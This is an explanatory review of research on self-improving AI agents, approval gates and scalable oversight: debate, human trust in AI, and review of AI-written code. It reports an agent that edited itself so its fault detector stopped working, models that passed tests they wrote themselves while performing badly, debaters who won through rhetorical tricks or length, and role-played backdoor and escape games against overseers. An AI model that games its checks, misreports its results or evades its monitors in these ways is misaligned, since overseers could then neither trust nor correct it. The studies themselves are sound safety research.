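The researchers found a misleading score in a smaller experiment. The language model sometimes wrote out the results of a tool that it had never run. The researchers asked the system to fix this fault, and used an automatic detector to score each version from 0 to 2. One version scored 1.67 by reducing the number of invented results. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, but its latest edit had stopped the detector from recognising invented results, and the fault remained.

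The agents could not see the detector's code while they edited themselves. Zhang and colleagues say that such tricks were more common when the agents could see it. Hiding the code was not enough, because the agent could still change something that the detector relied on. A hidden test also has to be protected from changes the agent could make to it or to anything it relies on.

An approval gate that used only this score would have selected the faulty version. People could tell the two apart because the edit was a few lines of readable code.

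### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the step that proposes improvements. This design works for programming because an agent that codes better can usually also edit its own code better. Learning to write better poetry would not help an agent do that.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent edit the step that proposes changes. A hyperagent has one part that solves tasks and another that edits the whole program, including itself. The editing part is initially told only to modify any part of the code. The hyperagent does not control the archive, the choice of parents or the tests.

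They tried the method in four domains:

- programming, using Polyglot again;
- paper review, in which the agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it;
- robot reward design, in which the agent writes a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements, and a training algorithm then teaches the robot to score highly;
- grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which they reserved for testing transfer.

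The researchers ran each method five times and reported the median. In programming, hyperagents did about as well as the original system, and their score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. The table gives the median test scores for the next two domains, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each run optimised for both domains together and produced 100 versions.

| Version of the system | Paper review | Robot reward design |
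|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with the editing part frozen | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for programming | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people to these tasks | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
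| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agent's judgement improved. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, so the scoring program could not read them. Its underlying model may already have been able to judge the papers reasonably well. In one run, a version that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so guessing would probably score about 0.5. Measured from that score, the improvement in judgement is closer to 20 points than to 71.

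The same problem makes the comparisons harder to interpret. A median of zero can mean that most runs never learned the format, and the wide intervals suggest that some runs did learn it and then scored fairly well. Learning the format is a real improvement, but a programmer could have supplied it in a few minutes. The fairest comparison is with the version that people had adapted to the tasks, which needed human work for each new subject. Hyperagents matched it, with higher medians in both domains but no statistically significant difference in either.

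The robot result is easier to take at face value. The agents first wrote formulas to train the robot to walk forward. They were then tested on a task they had never practised, which was to make the robot's body rise as high as possible. Hyperagents nearly always wrote formulas that made the robot jump, while the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine's formulas often made it only stand tall.

### Carrying the procedure to a new subject

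Hyperagents gave themselves tools nobody had asked for, such as a record of each version's scores and a file of lessons from earlier attempts. In one run, the agent described version 55 in its notes as 63% accurate at paper review but too harsh. By version 66, the agent was accepting 94% of papers and its accuracy had fallen to 52%. It recorded that an earlier correction had gone too far and wrote stricter criteria for the next version.

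Tools like these might help with any subject. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics tasks and used them to grade mathematics. They kept the editing part fixed, had it produce 50 new versions of the task-solving part, and measured how much the best version improved on the starting score.

| Part carried over from the earlier run | Median gain after 50 versions |
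|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| The task-solving part | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| The editing part | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both parts | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Nearly all the benefit came from the editing part, so the hyperagents had learned something about improving programs in general. This is the best evidence in these experiments that an agent can improve the way it makes improvements. Agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same test.

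The size of the gain again depends on a starting score of zero that reflects a formatting failure. The advantage of earlier experience also shrinks over a longer run. When Zhang and colleagues let every part keep changing for 200 versions, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. The experience gave them a head start, but there is no clear evidence that it raised their final score. An existing human-designed grader scored 0.670. Hyperagents that started from that grader raised its score to 0.700, and its score on the full set of problems from 56.1% to 60.1%.

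In a further experiment, the agents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. They started with random choice and soon wrote rules that balanced high-scoring versions against rarely tried ones, much like textbook methods. With these rules, the average score across the paper review and robot tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the rule written by people. None of these differences was statistically significant. Progress levelled off within a few hundred versions in all the experiments, so the results do not show improvement that keeps accelerating.

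### Agents that write their own tests

People wrote the tests in all of those experiments. An agent with a less familiar job might have to write its own tests, because nobody can write new ones after every edit. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an agent can judge itself with tests it wrote.

Researchers gave language models a simple program for playing an Atari video game and some tests for it. In each of ten rounds, the model could rewrite both the program and the tests. The tests produced a score from 0 to 1, which the model saw. The researchers also measured how well the program played over 30 complete games that the model never saw. These games differed slightly from normal play. For example, the console might repeat the previous move instead of making the new one.

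In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. GPT-5.5's final program scored a perfect 1.00 on the model's own tests but averaged 7.4 points in the game. A human player scores about 30.5, and random moves score 1.7.

Models also overrated their programs in games other than Breakout. Guo and colleagues tested seven models on five games. Every final program scored at least 0.70 on the model's own tests, yet 15 of the 35 did worse than random play. In the submarine game Seaquest, GPT-5.5 gave its program 1.00, but the program scored no points.

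A program can pass the tests its model wrote and still play badly, even if the model doesn't cheat. A model that misunderstands a game will probably build the same misunderstanding into its tests. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a program that scored 17.6 points. Its edits lowered the score to 7.5, raised it to 18.1 and finally lowered it to 12.2. The program passed almost all of the model's own tests throughout, so the model had no warning when its edits made the program worse.

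Guo and colleagues express the problem as an inequality. Let α be the probability that a gate rejects a harmless change and β the probability that it accepts a harmful one. For any gate that uses only the evidence the agent can see,

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the evidence differs between harmless and harmful changes, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). If the agent scores 1.00 on its tests in both cases and there is no other evidence, TV is 0 and the gate does no better than chance. If TV is 0.2, the gate's error rates for harmless and harmful changes add up to at least 80%, so at least one is 40% or more. No rule for reading the same evidence can get below this limit. An agent's tests can still be useful, because good tests give a high TV.

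### What a hidden test added

As a remedy, Guo and colleagues tried a hidden test that compares each new program with the current one. The system accepts the new program unless it does clearly worse. If the permitted loss were 10%, for instance, a new program would need to score at least 18 to replace one that scored 20. After a rejection, the system restores both the old program and the old tests. The model receives only a pass or fail result, which gives it little information for tailoring later programs to the hidden test.

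With the hidden test, GPT-5.5's average score on Breakout rose from 7.4 to 15.2, about half the human score. Each average comes from three runs with different random seeds. Guo and colleagues report that half the distance between the best and worst runs was 3.9 points without the hidden test and 7.6 with it. Three runs that vary this much are weak evidence that the test helped GPT-5.5. However, the average rose for all six models in the comparison, which would happen only one time in 64 if the test made no difference.

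Because that comparison gave the methods different numbers of proposals, Guo and colleagues ran a smaller one with equal numbers, and its results change the explanation.

| Gate (Breakout scores) | GPT-5.5, main experiment | GPT-5.5, equal proposals | Average of four models, equal proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| The agent's own tests, restoring the old version after a rejection | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 19.9 | 13.9 |
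| Hidden test | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 22.0 | 15.4 |

With equal proposals, a gate that used the agent's own tests achieved about four-fifths of the average gain. Much of the benefit came from the option to reject an edit and keep the old version, and the hidden test added less. This conflicts with the main experiment, where the same kind of gate produced no gain for GPT-5.5. The hidden test did best on average in both experiments, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

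Keeping the hidden test's results secret also seemed to help. When the researchers showed the models their hidden-test scores after a rejection, GPT-5.5's average fell from 15.2 to 8.3 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro's fell from 35.1 to 12.7. The other four models' averages fell less or not at all.

Even a score on a hidden test is only a proxy for performance. In one run, a gate that used such a test accepted a new program because the test score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2, although the score in the final evaluation had fallen from 17.6 to 13.8. The gate rejected the next 19 proposals, which prevented further losses but left the system with the worse program.

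### A permission check that goes out of date

A test that the agent cannot tamper with, and that is accurate when it runs, can still become misleading when conditions change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built the Darwin Gödel Machine, studied programs that need permission before they act. Language models repeatedly edited these programs to make them cheaper to run, under instructions to keep every permission rule.

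Suppose a program must check that it has permission each time it opens a file. In the experiment, a full check takes 12 units of work and opening the file takes 1, so 100 requests take 1,300. A more efficient program saves the result of its first check. Each permission has a version number that changes when somebody alters the permission, and looking up that number takes only 1 unit. If the number hasn't changed, the program reuses the saved result. The 100 requests now take about 210 units, and the program passes every test.

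The service then introduces delegated permission, in which one person's right to open a file can depend on somebody else's. If a director gives a manager access and the manager passes it on to the program, the program should lose access when the director withdraws the manager's. But the version number of the program's own permission doesn't change, so the program that saves its answers reuses the saved "yes" and opens a file it no longer has the right to open. The original program is still safe because it runs the full check every time.

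The edit was correct under the old rules, and the evidence for it was good, but the new rule removed an assumption that the evidence depended on. No one had attacked the system or told the editing model to weaken security.

### Old scores and stored repairs

Zhang and colleagues followed 48 histories of this kind. Half used OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving programs, and half used parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The editing model was either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The new rule came after the eighth edit, and every program the systems had selected before then had passed the full set of tests.

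In one set of runs, the systems kept choosing programs by their old scores. After 60 edits, 22 of the 48 histories had an unsafe program in use. In each of those 22, the archive also contained a correct program, but the system did not select it because the unsafe program still had a higher score from before the change.

In one case, the program from the third edit had a stored score of 0.108 but scored zero under the new tests. The archive also contained correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits, but after 100 edits the system was still choosing the one from the third. When the researchers retested everything in the archive, the system immediately switched to the one from the thirteenth, without needing any new code.

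| Result after 60 edits, out of 48 histories | Old scores | Everything tested again |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the original set of tests | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct on the original set of tests | 7 | 48 |
| Unsafe on independent tests | 25 | 3 |
| Fully correct on independent tests | 6 | 43 |

A fully correct program takes no forbidden action and does all the permitted work, so a program that refuses everything does not qualify. The original tests included the new rule. The independent tests combined events in more complicated ways, and neither the editing models nor the selection process used them.

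One of the three remaining unsafe programs had saved an answer for each request but only one version number for all of them. Suppose it has saved "yes" for requests A and B, and then a change in permissions raises the current version number from 5 to 6. When A comes in again, the program finds that its saved number is out of date, rechecks A and saves the number 6. When B comes in, the saved and current numbers match, so the program reuses the old "yes" without rechecking B. The original tests never presented the requests in an order that exposed this mistake.

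All 22 unsafe programs came from histories that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs more often failed by refusing permitted work. In a separate task built on Casbin, an existing piece of permission software, Sonnet's programs were the ones that stayed unsafe under old scores, so neither model was the safer editor in both tasks.

Re-testing worked well here partly because the researchers supplied tests for the new rule when they announced it. Outside an experiment, someone first has to notice that a rule has changed and work out which old results depended on it.

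### When every proposal fails

A gate also needs a rule for what happens when it rejects every proposed change. Many systems keep the current program, which is reasonable unless that program has just failed its tests, in which case the system keeps running with a known fault.

Zhang and colleagues gave two editing models the same 42 faulty programs and let each model propose two repairs per program. In 14 of the 84 cases, both repairs failed. Keeping the current program was unsafe in all 14, and going back to the original was safe. This was certain in advance because the original was known to be correct, but systems do end up with a faulty program and no working repair. In a longer experiment with 198 histories, every unsafe program still in use after full testing began had remained because the gate had rejected all the alternatives. Nearly all of these cases involved a weaker editing model,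 Qwen3 Coder.

Which program a model edits next also matters. Three other models, including Qwen3 Coder, tried to repair 42 faulty programs over six generations. When they edited the faulty version, 14 programs were still unsafe at the end, compared with only one when they started again from the original version. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired almost all the programs either way.

Returning to the original program every time would lose all the savings from later edits. A better rule is to return to any earlier version that passes the current tests, and to pause if none does. Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with looser ones in 288 matched histories, each lasting 12 generations. Under this rule, all 288 final programs were fully correct and cost 43.5% less to run, on average, than the originals. The loosest rule saved 60.9%, but only 193 of its programs were fully correct,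 so some of its savings came from skipping necessary checks.

The savings exclude the cost of testing. If each version handles only one batch before the next edit, testing costs more than the edits save. At 100 batches per version, the total cost is about 35% lower than the original program's.

Returning to a safe version this way resembles Scrivens's proposal to stay close to a known safe point, but it relies on tests instead of a mathematical guarantee. It therefore depends on the tests being right, which Zhang and colleagues assume throughout. They also wrote the permission tasks themselves. When they tried similar methods on existing simulations of airline and retail customer service, self-editing did not make the agents propose forbidden changes more often. After a customer withdrew consent, the agents proposed such a change in 63 of 672 cases before the edits and 57 of 672 afterwards.

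### What stayed fixed

In all four studies, the language model that wrote the edits had the same weights at the end as at the beginning. The agents improved the code around the model, or a separate program that it was editing. None of the experiments had one of the strongest AI systems retrain itself and then use the retrained version to plan the next round. Fan and colleagues' model edited its own weights, but it had only 27 billion of them, and each session started afresh.

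Keeping the model fixed probably limits how far the agents can improve, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge for the Darwin Gödel Machine. They suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training program and update the model too. The experiments didn't test this, so they can't show how fast a system that updates its own model would improve or whether it would level off in the same way. This matters because AI now helps with research at the companies that build it.

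These experiments are also a poor guide to how well people could check a system that retrains itself. The researchers exposed the false perfect score by reading a short edit, and traced the permission faults to particular lines of code. Retraining changes billions of numbers at once, and nobody can read those changes as they would read code. Developers would also have far fewer versions to compare. A two-week run of the Darwin Gödel Machine tested 80 new versions for about $22,000, but training a leading model 80 times would cost vastly more.

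Retraining can also change behaviour unrelated to the task. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* cites earlier research in which further training unintentionally weakened a model's safety, and training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in unrelated situations. Permission tests have a reasonable chance of catching a mistaken edit to a permission program, because the edit can affect only what that program does. Retraining could introduce a fault in almost anything the model does, including how it judges the next change.

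## Studies of people judging AI answers

When nobody can write a proof or a reliable test for an AI system's answer, a person has to read the answer and decide whether to accept it. The answer may draw on much more knowledge of the subject than that person has. Researchers have tried to make these judgements more accurate, mostly by giving the judge help from a second AI. They have also studied how people decide when to rely on an AI, and how checking changes when AI produces more work than people can read.

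### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge:

1. Two AI debaters receive the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
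4. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters who are asked where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to know about passports or think of every consideration, because each debater looks for the fact that most weakens the other's answer.

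The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues treat it as a claim to test, one that may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

### The analogy with complexity classes

Irving and colleagues show how much a debate could add in principle by replacing the human judge with a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm, *H*. *H* can settle a wider range of questions when the debate contains more statements.

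| Statements before the verdict | The answer to question *q* is yes if | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) accepts | P |
| One, by Alice | for some *x*, *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts | NP |
| Two, by Alice and then Bob | for some *x* and every reply *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | the pattern continues, with Alice and Bob alternating | PSPACE |

NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are hard to find. PSPACE, which limits memory instead of time, is probably far larger.

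Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are really 78,498. The judge can't count them, so Alice must also state how many fall in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob names a half with a wrong figure, Alice splits that half again, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge then checks whether that number is prime.

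The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly. Bob has to be able to count primes himself to know which half contains the mistake. The result also assumes that the judge never makes errors on the easy final step, but human judges do.

### Stories the judge could not read

The best-known positive result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two AI debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judges had not. For each question, the debaters each argued for a different one of two possible answers over three rounds. They could quote the story, and software marked the quotations that appeared in it.

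In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single AI argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks it questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. The debate result fits the hope that persuasion helps the truthful side more. But the judges relied heavily on the verified quotations, and few real questions come with a text that settles them. The 21 human judges were also those who remained after training and a selection test.

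*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. However, on tasks where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering the question themselves. Consultancy is also fairly easy to beat, since half of all consultants argue for a wrong answer.

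A further test let the AI choose which answer to defend. When it argued alone, as a consultant, judges were equally convinced whether it had chosen correctly or not. When it faced an opponent, judges caught wrong choices much more often but also rejected a few more right ones.

### Human judges and newer debaters

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, removed the hidden text. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, and the 507 human participants were not experts. The questions were about scientific and technical developments that few people know well, and the researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. For instance, a participant might believe that supersonic airliners never existed, then have to judge a claim about American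 policy towards them in the 1970s.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Accuracy changed little with consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The result is encouraging but weaker than the paper's title suggests. The debate percentages correspond to 92 judges, with 38 right before the debate and 53 after. If all 92 had guessed, 53 or more would have been right about one time in eleven. The debate and consultancy groups also started ten points apart, and the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

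Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When the researchers grouped judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

In the same experiments, the debates that helped people did not reliably help AI judges. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These mixed results matter because human time is expensive and developers would like models to judge most debates.

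### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories, in which one AI accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: planting an idea early, arguing at greater length, reasoning fallaciously or using professional-sounding jargon.

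On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They worked for either side, so they weakened the link between winning and being right. The study was too small to establish the effect of any one trick. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an average trick would probably have a smaller effect. Training could similarly select for tricks that sway judges, since it rewards whatever wins.

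Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, with the truthful side first in two and second in the other two. The gap could therefore come from the speaking order, which would be a serious flaw in debate, or the stories where the truthful side spoke second may have been harder.

Only 30% of participants could say which side had used a trick. Those who could were less likely to agree with that side (48% against 63%). Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Telling people to look for such evidence might help, although those who did so unprompted may just have been better judges.

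### Training with a weaker judge

Those experiments used models that had already been trained. Debate was originally meant for training models, a process in which thousands of verdicts shape the model and it can learn to exploit any weakness in the judge. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the model's score keeps rising while the quality of its work falls.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. In the ordinary method, the judge read a solution and decided whether it was correct. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, arguing against each solution before the judge voted. The judge voted eight times, so a solution with six of the eight votes scored 0.75 and the critic scored 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only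 to measure the results.

Under the ordinary method, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the ordinary method and that result. The lasting accuracy is more useful than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

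The improvement depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The limit fixed this but also stopped the critic from explaining complicated faults. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce a critic that deceives the judge by default unless developers take such precautions. They report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 produced a critic that won with spurious objections.

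A safety argument needs more than a better training signal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that such an argument must also assume that training converges, the model explores enough alternatives, and debaters can't hide a flaw inside a complicated argument.

### Flaws that are too costly to find

Researchers call an argument obfuscated when it contains a false step that nobody has enough computation to find. Suppose a dishonest debater presents such an argument in 100 plausible-looking steps, one of which is false. The honest opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but can't show which step is false. If the opponent challenges a step at random, there is a 99% chance that the step is sound and the liar wins.

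Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into the problem around 2020 while studying debates between people about counterintuitive physics questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) suggests a fallback in which the judge decides only when one side has positively proved its case. That is safer, but debate could then settle fewer questions, because many true conclusions would go unproved.

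Cross-examination, an older change to the debate rules, deals with a related form of evasion. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a debater may erase its opponent's memory of the current debate and ask whether some statement is true. The opponent must then answer without information about which answer would suit its argument. This exposes a debater that changes position to escape criticism, but it doesn't help if nobody can find the flaw in an argument.

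Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each and does not have to find the false one. The prover must then pick a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

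In the example, the estimator could say that each step is 99% likely to be true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion. If the prover also doesn't know where the flaw is, it has no good way to attack those estimates. The honest side can therefore win without much more computing power than the dishonest side.

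But a true argument with 100 equally delicate steps would look just as weak. The guarantee therefore requires a stability condition: slight changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the conclusion. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the work as an analysis of when such debates remain sound. The guarantee is a theorem about idealised debaters, and it does not establish how many real questions have arguments stable enough to qualify.

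### How oversight depends on the gap

All these methods become harder to use as the system gets further ahead of its judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo ratings, the scoring method used in chess. If an overseer has a rating of *G* in some game and the system trying to evade it has a rating of *E*, the overseer wins with probability

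*p* = 1/(1 + 10^((*E* − *G*)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a deficit of 400 points gives one chance in 11.

The researchers had language models of different strengths play four games. In debate, the judge had to find the truth. In Mafia, villagers had to identify a hidden killer. In the third game, an overseer looked for deliberately hidden malicious behaviour (a backdoor) in a program. The fourth was a role-played attempt by an AI to escape from a company. For each game, they estimated how skill at overseeing and skill at evading rose with a model's general ability. They assumed that skill stays flat until a player is able enough to play at all, then rises steadily, and levels off once the player has mastered the game.

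Skill at overseeing and skill at deceiving need not improve together. Better models were better judges of debates but no better at winning them with a false answer, which is encouraging for debate. In the backdoor game, general ability helped the evader more than the overseer, but this was because stronger models more often wrote working backdoors, not because they hid them better.

Engels and colleagues then asked whether a chain of overseers would help. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the final system is 400 points more able than the first overseer, skill rises in line with ability, and overseers have a 400-point advantage over evaders of equal ability.

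| Steps in the chain | Overseer's advantage at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 58% |
| 3 | 267 | 56% |
| 4 | 300 | 52% |

Two steps are best here because they balance the greater safety of smaller gaps against the added chances to fail with more steps. Without the initial advantage, a single step has a 9% chance of success and two steps have a 6% chance.

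Engels and colleagues estimated success rates at a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the skills they had measured and the best number of steps. The rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape game. The debate rate is the highest, but it is only 1.7 percentage points above what a judge would get by flipping a coin.

These estimates come from older models told to play a role, and the calculation assumes that failures at different steps are independent. But a mistaken approval could easily make the next one more likely, because the approved model becomes the overseer. The multiplication still illustrates how risk accumulates in a system that keeps modifying itself. If each round of oversight succeeds 99% of the time and a single failure is irreversible, the chance of avoiding failure drops below half after 69 rounds.

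### Relying too much and too little

Outside a controlled debate, people also have to decide how often to check a system. John Lee and Katrina See argued in *Trust in Automation* (2004) that designers should aim for appropriate reliance, in which people's trust matches what the machine can do. A pharmacist with well-calibrated trust would rarely question a program that is nearly always right about doses, but would look up every answer if it often missed dangerous drug combinations.

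People find it difficult to judge AI answers. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the person performed better alone and to hurt when the AI did.

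A person can make a good AI system's results worse by overruling it. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its user overrules 20 of the answers without being able to tell the right ones from the wrong ones. About 18 of those 20 answers were right, so the user spoils 18 and corrects 2, leaving about 74 right answers. Overruling the AI helps only if more than half the overruled answers are wrong, and this gets harder to achieve as the AI improves.

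*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant or people working alone. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges had some sense of when they were right. Accuracy after the debate was 61% across all the verdicts analysed, but 74% among those in which the judge reported at least 75% confidence. An organisation could act on confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert, but about a quarter of the confident verdicts were wrong, which would be far too many for high-stakes decisions.

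Reliance also varies with the type of work. Pranav V and colleagues cite a survey of 410 software developers in which even daily users initially accepted few of an AI's suggestions. A low acceptance rate can mean careful checking or needless distrust, and telling which requires knowing how good the suggestions were.

### What a trust survey measures

Surveys can reach far more people than experiments, but they measure attitudes. Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). About 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

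The share of people willing to trust AI was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. People in both groups use many of the same products, and differences in wealth, news coverage, personal experience or alternatives to AI could affect their trust even when the systems are equally accurate.

The answers about unchecked work are more informative, though they depend on people remembering and admitting what they did. They also don't show whether an employee failed to check an important report or a lunch invitation.

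### Code review at volume

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, used records rather than recollections to follow 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect.

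The company reached the goal in ten months. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

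The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one, and the number that went through without human review rose roughly ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without commenting. The median size of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61.

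The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes did not lead to more bug fixes in the following two weeks. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but not against a slow one. Their measures miss security holes, service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain. Some faults may also go unnoticed for longer because fewer people are reading the code.

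The study covered one company with an unusually generous AI budget, and it did not randomly assign developers to use AI. But reviewers would face the same pressure anywhere that AI speeds up writing more than reading. If a self-modifying system proposed changes to itself as quickly as these developers proposed changes to their product, and a person had to approve each one, reviewers could soon be approving most of them without comment.

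### Whether AI can do the checking

AI could check AI, as the company largely did. AI reviewers don't get tired, and they notice things that people miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study, 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The study found that 81.8% of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct. Adding an AI to a human panel would therefore be useful.

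Replacing the panel is riskier because AI reviewers' criticisms overlap more than people's do. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people. Three AI reviewers covered 83.0% of the parts of the papers that human panels commented on, but only 46.3% of the panels' specific criticisms. Each extra AI reviewer therefore adds less protection than an independent one would, as with Lean's two kernels.

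Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that asking a model the same question repeatedly exposes errors that come and go, but a mistake it learned in training will appear in every answer. The agents that gave their own failing video-game programs high marks had the same problem. Using different models can help expose such mistakes. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 lowered accuracy slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, whereas discussion among seven judges drawn from several companies' models raised it from 58.3% to 64.3%. But models trained on much the same text may still share many errors, and people share errors too.

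AI can do nearly all the work, and human opinion adds little, when answers can be checked independently, such as by a proof checker or a measurement. The case for human judges is strongest when the only evidence that an answer is good is another model's approval.

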